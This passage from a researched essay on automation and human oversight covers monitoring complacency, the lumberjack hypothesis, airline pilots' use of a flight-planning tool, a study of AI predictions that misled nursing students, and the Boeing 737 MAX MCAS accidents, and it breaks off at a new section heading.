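A small model shows how strong this point is. Suppose each look at the machine costs *c*, because it takes attention from other work. Failures come at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed failure costs *L* for every hour until someone sees it. A person who looks every *T* hours will notice a failure *T*/2 hours late on average, so the total cost per hour is

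c/T + λLT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c / λL)

If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. A person who follows this rule perfectly will be slow to notice the rare failure. If the failure is visible for only ten seconds, as in the engine experiments, she may well miss it. To show that she was complacent, an investigator would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

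This is a fair criticism of the engine experiments, since the researchers counted how many faults people detected, not how often they looked, and had told people to focus on the other two tasks. But the results do not match what sensible monitors would do very well. By the rule above, people whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes should have looked nearly twice as often as people whose automation missed two, yet they did not catch a significantly larger share. The variable group also received the same instructions, caught far more faults and did no worse at its other tasks, so the constant group could apparently have monitored better with little or no loss elsewhere.

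Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic complaint that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no result could prove it false, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. Saying that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent explains nothing if the only sign of his complacency is that he missed the warning. Dekker and Hollnagel advised researchers to study what people do and to rely less on guesses about their states of mind. Two decades later, they extended the criticism to their whole field, tracing its ironies to the habit of treating people as components of a work system.

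Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to the critics in a 2010 review. They agreed that complacency has to mean monitoring less than some standard requires, and they treated it as a matter of where people direct their attention. They said it arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. They reported that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

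This is a good answer to the charge that the idea can't be proved false. If competition for attention causes the problem, the problem should shrink without the competing tasks, and in 1993 it did. But the answer also supports much of Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism, because self-satisfaction is no longer part of the explanation. Saying that people neglected the gauges because they were busy with the joystick would be just as informative.

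*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) had already shown that complacency could be explained without referring to the pilot's state of mind. Connectionist models are computer simulations built from many simple linked units, whose links change with experience. This one reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and occasionally returning control to the operator. It was fitted to known results, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

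Another approach is to ask people what they are thinking about. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), six men steered a drone around obstacles on a radar screen for 45 minutes and, on another day, watched automation do the same job. About every two minutes, a second screen displayed a question about where their attention had just been. In the first half of each session, the typical participant reported that his mind was wandering 40% of the time, whether he was steering or watching. In the second half, the figure was still 40% when he was steering but 80% when he was watching.

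Six people are too few to settle much, and the frequent questions may have affected the behaviour they were meant to measure. The study did measure something specific, as Dekker and Hollnagel recommended, but its discussion has the fault they criticised. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that complacency might explain both why the men rated watching as less work than steering and why their thoughts wandered, although the study had no separate measure of complacency.

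A study of pilots by Casner and Schooler found no significant link between the level of automation and mind wandering. The pilots' minds wandered more when they were not interacting with their surroundings and when everything seemed under control. Automation may therefore do harm mainly by leaving people with nothing to act on.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

The experiments so far mostly compare ways of monitoring automation that does a fixed share of the work. A designer also has to decide how large that share should be. A system in a power station might only display readings, or it might also suggest what has gone wrong, or even fix the problem itself. Researchers call these increasing degrees of automation.

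The lumberjack hypothesis takes its name from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. It predicts that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails. The proposed reason is that people lose situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what the system is currently doing. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who adds automation gives up some safety during failures in exchange for better routine performance.

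Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 studies that varied the degree of automation. Each study measured routine performance and either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. They acknowledge that the pooled studies included few real operators in realistic settings.

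That weakness is serious. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone but students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They then examined the four separately, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the measure rose with each step up in automation and 0 means no relation. For routine performance, a study of airline pilots scored 1, as the hypothesis predicts, but the study of military personnel scored −0.82, the opposite of the prediction. The other two, one of them with air traffic controllers, scored 0.

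These numbers are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. The method gives two conditions different ranks only when the difference between them is statistically significant, so a study too small to detect a real effect also scores 0. Only the study of air traffic controllers had a score for the main task after the automation failed, and that score was 0. The 18 studies therefore contain almost no evidence from professionals for or against the prediction that matters most to safety.

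In a study published in 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed operators carry out test procedures in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, and compared manual work with three degrees of computer help. Contrary to the lumberjack model, more automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

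Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the model. Their best objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working throughout. Working automation might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but that is little evidence of how people cope when the automation itself fails.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference. The published paper had no measure of routine performance, although the hypothesis concerns a trade-off between routine work and failures. An early table in Jamieson and Skraaning, from what appears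 to be the same experiment, lists a performance score under routine work but none under failure, which suggests the study does not fit neatly into either category. Finally, the operators' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop followed the pattern the model predicts.

Wickens and colleagues accept that the reply does not show the hypothesis holds for experienced operators, and they call its application to real workplaces an open issue. The pooled experiments support the trade-off for people with a few hours of training on fairly simple tasks, but nobody has shown convincingly whether it holds in a control room.

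In practice, it is also hard to say whether one system has "more" or "less" automation than another. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had tried to rank their flight automation in levels. Pilots could turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids separately or in combination, so no single order made sense, and several airlines gave up the ranking. A designer could still ask whether adding a particular aid will make its failure harder to handle, which may be the more useful form of the hypothesis.

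### Giving the task back

In the engine experiments, people monitored best when the automation's reliability varied, but airlines would not want a warning system that became less reliable every ten minutes. A more practical remedy is to return the automated task to the person from time to time.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of deciding when to return an automated task to a person temporarily. One followed a fixed schedule, and the other depended on the person's performance. Both improved people's monitoring of the automation. The second method leaves good monitors alone, but in a real job, unlike a fixed schedule, it requires measuring how well a person is monitoring. That is difficult when the machine almost never fails, because there are hardly any failures to test the person with.

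The first experiment in the 1992 report tested whether frequent switching might itself be disruptive. Twenty-four people did the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks in ten-minute blocks. Eighteen of them worked first by hand, then with one task automated, then by hand again, and repeated the sequence four times. The other six never had any automation, for comparison. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people took back the automated task.

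By contrast, people who had relied on constant automation did not fully recover in the experiment where it stopped working for the last 20 minutes. They had used it for 100 minutes by then, over four sessions, compared with ten minutes at a time here. Short spells of automation may therefore be safer than long ones, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, and Parasuraman and colleagues said the effects of longer cycles still needed to be tested.

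People were not good supervisors even in short spells. The researchers had put small deviations into the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked people to report any they had noticed. People reported between a quarter and a half of them, depending on the task. The researchers did not ask after every block, to keep people from hunting for deviations. The figures therefore measure what people notice in passing and probably understate what they could find if they tried.

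A simpler remedy is to make the operator confirm each action the automation takes. In the drone study, the men had to press a button every time the automation changed course, so that they acted as often when watching as when steering. Their minds still wandered more when watching. Choosing which way to turn requires some thought about the obstacle, but a person can acknowledge a turn without judging whether it was right.

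Giving the whole task back to a person avoids that weakness, because the person has to make the decisions again. But when the machine does the job better, performance will probably be worse during each manual spell. A plant or an airline can limit this loss by choosing quiet periods for manual work, though people then practise mainly in easy conditions and failures may come in hard ones. The remedy is also unavailable for tasks that no person can do by hand, and Bainbridge's objection to human monitoring is strongest for those tasks.

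## Pilots and a flight planner with an incomplete model of the weather

In the engine display experiments, people had to notice when the automation missed a fault. Automation can also work as designed and still give bad advice because of a parametrisation gap, as the navigation app did when it lacked the van's height. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested whether airline pilots would fill such a gap, and whether this depended on how much the computer proposed.

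Airliners often change route in flight, usually because the weather has not developed as expected. The new route has to be safe, but it should also save fuel, avoid turbulence and get the plane there on time. Layton and colleagues built a tool for planning these changes. It showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map of the United States, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

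The flight planner had three versions. In the first, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that aircraft fly between, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes. The second added a search function. The pilot could set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The third had all of this, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. For this suggestion, it allowed no turbulence or rain.

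Thirty pilots from eight major airlines volunteered. They had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The researchers assigned ten at random to each version, trained them, and had them think aloud while replanning the same four flights in the same order.

### The flight to San Antonio

In all three versions, the computer treated the forecast as fact, with no allowance for error. The researchers chose the third flight, using real weather data, so that this omission would matter.

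The summer flight was from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Two minutes after take-off, thunderstorms were scattered across the pilot's route. Some reached 43,000 feet, and his aircraft could not climb above 33,000. In the automatic version, the computer proposed an eastern route. That route met the computer's limits if the forecast was exactly right, but it passed between two large, severe storms and extremely close to where the forecast placed an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two might grow and close the gap. The computer would find a western route if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, and Layton and colleagues considered that route much more reasonable.

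Airline pilots know that forecasts can be wrong and that thunderstorms grow. Yet four of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route. So did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route, and one of the ten who drew their own.

These numbers are small. In a longer report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, which here means four pilots instead of one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The middle figure is also uncertain. *Enroute Flight Planning*, an interim report by Smith and McCoy (1991), counted none of the first nine pilots in that group as choosing the eastern route. Adding a tenth pilot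 could raise that count only to one, not three, so the team presumably changed how it classified some routes.

Smith and McCoy report that all four pilots who followed the automatic suggestion called it a very poor choice in the debriefing. They knew how storms behave and could draw any route they liked, but they seem to have missed that the forecast might be wrong. However, the debriefing also made the right answer easier to see, because the researchers asked about the full range of routes, including ones the pilot had not considered.

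### How a suggestion changes the work

The other three flights help explain what went wrong. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route. For the flights from Oakland and Albuquerque, the count includes every pilot who passed the storm on the same side as that route.

| Flight | Computer's route | Drew their own | Could ask for a route | Received one automatically |
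|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | North, close to the storm; reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North; the best choice | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | East; poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North; acceptable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The Portland flight gives the strongest evidence that the version of the tool affected what pilots thought about. All the pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who drew their own routes stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

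Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single decision. A pilot drawing a northern route reached a fix where he had to choose between turning towards his destination and continuing past the storm. He zoomed in and saw that the turn would take him close to the forecast storm, which led him to ask what would happen if the storm moved. One pilot wondered aloud how much further north he could go. Pilots given a finished route by the computer mostly looked at it on the national map, saw that it missed the storm, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it.

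A suggested route can make pilots less likely to notice weather that the planner's model leaves out. Pilots who build a route themselves have to make a series of small decisions, and one of these may lead them to consider the relevant part of the forecast. When pilots receive a finished route, the planner has already made those decisions, and they can still examine each one but have no prompt to do so.

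Pilots who received the suggestion still looked at the weather. On the Portland flight, nine of the ten pilots in both the drawing group and the automatic group opened the radar display. The only clear difference was that all ten in the drawing group looked at the detailed airways, compared with five in the automatic group. Someone checking a log of which screens the pilots opened would find little wrong with how the automatic group worked. The two groups had much the same information but used it to answer different questions.

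The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio had also thought about their choice. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the drawing group and three in the group that could ask. One pilot compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then drew a western route, but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. That left the computer's route, which he took. In the debriefing he said he would prefer to go west.

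Several pilots in the automatic group similarly rejected the alternative for one fault without checking the computer's suggestion for worse ones. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. It saves effort in complicated decisions, but it can rule out the best option over a minor flaw. The one pilot in the drawing group who chose the eastern route used the same strategy, comparing each fix only with its immediate neighbours and never considering whether going west would be better overall. The computer therefore did not cause the bad strategy. Its suggestion mattered because it was the option left after a pilot had rejected the others.

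On the Oakland flight, by contrast, the computer's help clearly improved the result. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of the storm, where they would meet headwinds. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot who drew his own route went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues concluded that "avoid excessive automation in order to keep the person involved" is too simple a rule, because people make poor plans on their own too.

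### Time pressure, inexperience or trust

Time pressure probably does not explain the difference between the groups. The session lasted three hours, about half of it training, which left well over an hour for four flights. Layton and colleagues mention no time limit, and some pilots made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Any pressure would also have affected all three groups. The effect could be stronger in a real cockpit, which is busier, but the experiment does not show that.

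Unfamiliarity with the tool might explain more. Smith and McCoy say the researchers trained each pilot until he was proficient, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between performance and either flying experience or experience with computers. But with ten people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate link. None of the pilots had used the tool long enough to learn that it tended to plan routes close to storms. After months of use, they might learn to check for that or might stop checking.

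Reasonable trust is harder to rule out as an explanation. Everyone had the same flights in the same order, so the automatic group had already received two sensible suggestions before the San Antonio flight. On the Oakland flight, accepting the suggestion would have been better than the choice that four of the ten unaided pilots made. The pilots in the automatic group therefore had some reason to think the computer gave good suggestions.

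Most of the pilots spent time working out alternatives, which they would not have done if they had simply trusted the computer. Trust could still explain why they gave the suggestion the benefit of the doubt once they had found a fault in the alternative. The experiment cannot separate trust from the effect of seeing a suggestion early. Separating them would require giving some pilots a poor suggestion on their first flight and giving others the same suggestion only after they had made their own plan.

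Layton and colleagues called "overreliant" and "overtrusting" "rather shallow labels" that explain little about how the tool changes a pilot's reasoning. Dekker and Hollnagel later made the same complaint about the term "complacency". The account of the zoomed-in map is more useful to a designer than either label because it identifies when one group thought about uncertainty and the other did not. But it relies on the researchers' interpretation of what pilots said and did, which they formed after seeing the results. They had predicted generally that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that this would happen on the Portland flight. They admitted to making the same kind of oversight as their pilots.

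### Brittleness

A system is brittle if it performs well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails abruptly in others. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes the usual safeguard, which is to have a person make the final decision. The study tested this safeguard using the three versions of the flight planner, with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff on the ground who plan flights and follow their progress. It found that a suggestion made early in a person's work on a problem can influence how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. The pilots appear to be the same 30 as in the 1994 paper, so the new evidence comes from the dispatchers.

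Brittleness makes the operator's job harder in a way that an error rate doesn't show. Suppose one planner gives a bad route on one flight in fifty at random, and another gives bad routes only when storms are growing quickly, which also happens on one flight in fifty. Both are right 98% of the time, but the second may be right for months and then wrong several times in one stormy week, always for the same reason. A pilot who knows the reason only has to guard against it on stormy days. If he doesn't know it, he is no better protected than with the first planner, and the long run of good routes may make him less careful.

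According to Smith and McCoy, designers can leave such gaps when they fail to foresee a type of situation, misjudge how the program will respond to it, accept a known limitation because of time, cost or technology, or make a slip when writing the specification. Designers can give specific warnings only about problems they have foreseen. The flight planner's designers could have warned pilots about its treatment of forecasts, which was a known limitation.

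### Letting the person go first

Layton and colleagues proposed several ways to keep the computer's help without its bad effects. The computer could present its best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. It could warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. They cautioned that pilots might then consider only the routes the computer presented, and miss a better one or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

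Another approach is for the person to solve the problem first and the computer to then check the solution and comment on possible mistakes. Software that does this is called a critiquing system. It does not need to be able to solve the whole problem itself, which is an advantage when its knowledge is incomplete.

Philip Smith, one of the flight planner's designers, also worked on a critiquing system for blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack the donor's red cells, and a mistake can make the transfusion dangerous. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists using the critiquing system with technologists working without computer support. Across four test cases, the group with the system misidentified antibodies significantly less often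 (p < 0.000005).

That result is strong evidence that the system helped, but it does not show that criticism works better than suggestions, because the other group had neither. Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich (*Immunohematology*, posted online 2020) made a more direct comparison in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis on request, while the other monitored technologists as they did the analysis and criticised their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis for them.

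This comparison supports the idea that people reason better when they do the work themselves first, but the study was small and preliminary, and its task differed from flight planning. A technologist can usually check an answer about a blood sample against a set of test results, whereas a pilot has to judge what the weather will do next.

A critic also lacks whatever facts its designers left out. If the flight planner had critiqued routes to San Antonio using its default limits, it would have flagged the western route for some forecast turbulence, and it might not have flagged the eastern one. But the pilot would at least have thought about the storms before reading the critique, which gives him a better chance of recognising bad advice. A critic would also keep some of the benefit of automation, since it could have pointed out the headwinds to the south on the Oakland flight.

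The drawback is that a person has to do the task every time. That may be acceptable for an unusual reroute, but it defeats the purpose of automation bought to save work.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Three decades after the flight planning experiments, researchers at the same university, Ohio State, studied a similar problem with many more people. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods described the study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They did well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

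Everyone could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied whether the AI also gave the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency care, marked data relevant to the patient's condition, did both, or did neither.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the measure reflects how well people distinguished the two kinds of patient. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for safe patients, a difference of 4 points. A fall of 100% would leave no difference between the two groups, and after a fall of 120% she would be slightly more concerned about the safe patients.

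The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy without AI. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, participants consistently got it wrong. They had the relevant knowledge, as the pilots on the San Antonio flight did, and could have made up for the algorithm's weakness, but the prediction stopped them from using that knowledge well. According to AI Frontiers, further analysis suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that neither laziness nor a deliberate decision to defer to the AI explained the results.

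An average can hide this harm. As a rough illustration, suppose every prediction were either as good as the best ones in the study or as bad as the worst, with a gain of *g* in the first case and a loss of *l* in the second. AI would improve average performance as long as the share of misleading predictions stayed below

g / (g + l)

At the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, the limit is about 36%. A hospital could therefore use an AI that misled its nurses on one patient in five, and their judgements would still be better on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to that fifth of patients. A nurse who worries too much about a stable patient wastes some time, but one who worries too little about a deteriorating patient may arrive too late.

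The study is a limited guide to hospital wards. Most participants were undergraduates, and they judged old cases on a screen, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) notes that the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform. The study also did not test whether people did better if they recorded their own judgement before seeing the prediction, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the timing of the prediction.

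Explanations helped little. Adding the marked data to a prediction did not significantly change the results, and the marks alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support an inaccurate prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have given the explanations more influence, but that would not necessarily have helped. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant benefit over having none.

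Morey and his colleagues are also drawing up principles for designing such machines. The first is that a machine should show people how its model of the world differs from reality, even when it cannot detect the difference. The flight planner could have displayed a note that its routes assumed a perfect forecast, or drawn each storm with a margin for error. Designers can do this only for omissions they know about, so the team also wants to test people and machines together on difficult cases, including ones where the machine performs badly.

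## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation acting on a false reading

Unlike the flight planner, which could only suggest a route, software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner could move part of the tail without the pilot's agreement. On two flights, it repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

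### What the software did

The MAX is a newer version of the 737-800 with larger engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how the aircraft had won approval. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during development that the new engines and their reshaped housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high, according to Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019).

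MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand and had retracted the flaps, the wing panels extended for take-off and landing. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

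When the sensor reads correctly, this cycle ends by itself. The nose comes down, the angle of attack falls below the threshold, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it was. But if the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the reading can stay above the threshold throughout normal flight. The cycle then doesn't end, and MCAS activates again five seconds after each correction by the pilot.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. This was partly because Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", the second mildest of four categories, and a milder category requires less protection. The NTSB found that Boeing had included MCAS in its safety analysis of the trim system, so Sidney Dekker and David Woods slightly overstate the case in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering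 and Decision Making*. They say that MCAS was not part of the aircraft's safety case, and that nobody therefore saw a need for the usual backup sensors and cross-checks. But Boeing's simulator tests for the trim system analysis did not include a false sensor reading. In 2015 a Boeing employee had asked whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern.

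### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, after two days of airspeed and altitude faults on the captain's display, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and turned off the power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing they reported several faults, but not that they had needed the cutout switches.

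A different crew took off from Jakarta at 6:20 the next morning. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a possible stall. Within 40 seconds the crew also got alerts that the airspeed readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, followed by the same alert for altitude. All these warnings came from one bad sensor, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude. The captain asked the first officer for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem", although MCAS had not yet done anything.

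At 6:22:33 the flaps were fully in, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed the nose back up and told the first officer to extend the flaps. Extending them disabled MCAS for about two and a half minutes, but the pilots had no way of knowing that, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Other automatic trim continued to make small adjustments, which probably made the pattern harder to see.

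Meanwhile, the first officer took over a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The flaps were retracted during the search, with no discussion of this on the voice recording. MCAS started again at 6:25:27.

Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the crew countered it every time. It trimmed nose-down for about 96 seconds in all, and the crew trimmed nose-up for about two minutes. The first officer read through the airspeed checklist while a controller gave the crew one heading after another. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

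At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over the controls. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, which ended at 6:31:54, automatic trim moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only about 10. He was pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force. When he said the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK.

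| Time | What the left sensor indicated | What was true | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:20, take-off | Angle of attack about 21 degrees above the right sensor's | An ordinary take-off | Shaking column; airspeeds and altitudes that disagreed |
| 6:22, flaps in | Nose too high; 18 degrees shortly afterwards | Nose not too high; right sensor at −3 degrees shortly afterwards | The same warnings, a heavier column and a turning trim wheel |
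| 6:25 to 6:30 | Nose still too high after every correction | Aircraft flying near 5,000 feet | The same signs, 21 times, with no message about MCAS |
| 6:31, first officer flying | Nose still too high | A dive that reached over 10,000 feet a minute | Falling altitude, a very heavy column and, near the end, ground warnings |

### Literal-minded automation

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines. Dekker and Woods use the term for a system that cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the real one. Such a system takes actions that are right for its model but may be wrong for the real situation. Pushing the nose down would have been sensible if the nose really had been that high.

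This is a parametrisation gap, but a different kind from the one in the navigation app. The app had no height for the van, whereas MCAS had a false value for the angle of attack. The right-hand sensor was giving the correct value, but the crew had no way to make MCAS use it.

Someone then has to detect that the automation is doing the wrong thing, diagnose the cause and redirect it. Dekker and Woods describe three properties that make this hard. Automation is *strong* when it has a lot of authority over what happens. They write that MCAS had about twice the effect of the pilot's opposing control input and kept reactivating. The designers had given it this authority without the pilots' knowledge. Automation is *silent* when people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next, and *difficult to direct* when they can't easily change what it does.

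Dekker and Woods also say that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with their trim switches. The Lion Air flight doesn't fully support this, since the captain countered it 21 times by holding his switch for longer. He could keep the aircraft flying, but he had to keep correcting the trim without knowing why.

The crew of Lion Air 610 plainly noticed that something was wrong but failed to diagnose it. The Ethiopian crew got further. After the first accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a change to the flight manual that described repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. When MCAS activated, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The pilots could then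 trim only by turning a wheel by hand, and Dekker and Woods say that aerodynamic forces on the tail made this ineffective at that speed. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief uses of electric trim, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Correctly diagnosing the problem may therefore not be enough if the only way to stop the automation also disables something the person needs. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, says pilots must be able to override or disengage such systems instantly. MAX pilots could do so, but this also disabled their electric trim.

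Researchers had studied milder versions of this problem since the 1980s. Modern autopilots have many modes, and the same dial may set the angle of descent in one mode and the speed of descent in another. Nadine Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for knowing which mode is active and what it will do. An automation surprise occurs when the crew expects one behaviour and gets another, for example because the system has changed mode without a direct instruction. In a 1996 passage quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*, an FAA team wrote that it often heard about such surprises. MCAS was an extreme case because the Lion Air pilots had never heard of it and so could not keep track of it.

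*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) proposes that cockpit displays should show the crew the automation's goal, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. The MAX had an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but according to Dekker and Woods it did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this, but the FAA learned of it only after the first accident. The alert was not available on the Lion Air aircraft, where it would have pointed the crew to the sensor but not to the system acting on the sensor's reading.

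### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the stabiliser when it shouldn't. It rated the danger as only "major" because it expected pilots to deal with it. The NTSB lists four of the assumptions behind this:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
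- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column, by trimming again or changing the aircraft's configuration.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the false reading that might cause this, so the column did not shake and the airspeeds and altitudes did not disagree. The pilots faced a single problem with fairly clear signs. The Lion Air crew had been dealing with other warnings for two minutes before MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

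The third assumption came close to what the Lion Air captain did. He trimmed again and changed the configuration by having the flaps extended, but MCAS resumed after each trim correction and again once the flaps were retracted.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Boeing's reasoning was also somewhat circular, because it counted on pilots responding promptly when it chose the hazard category, and that category then determined how much protection the system needed, including protection for the pilots. Bainbridge had argued that people are often asked to take over when they are least able to, and Boeing's test left out many of the conditions that make taking over difficult.

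This is good evidence that the assumptions were unsafe, but it cannot show how often crews would fail. Only three crews faced the fault on the flights the NTSB considered. All three responded differently, and one landed safely. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. To measure the risk, researchers would have to test many crews on the complete failure, with every alert, without telling them beforehand.

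### Would a second sensor have been enough?

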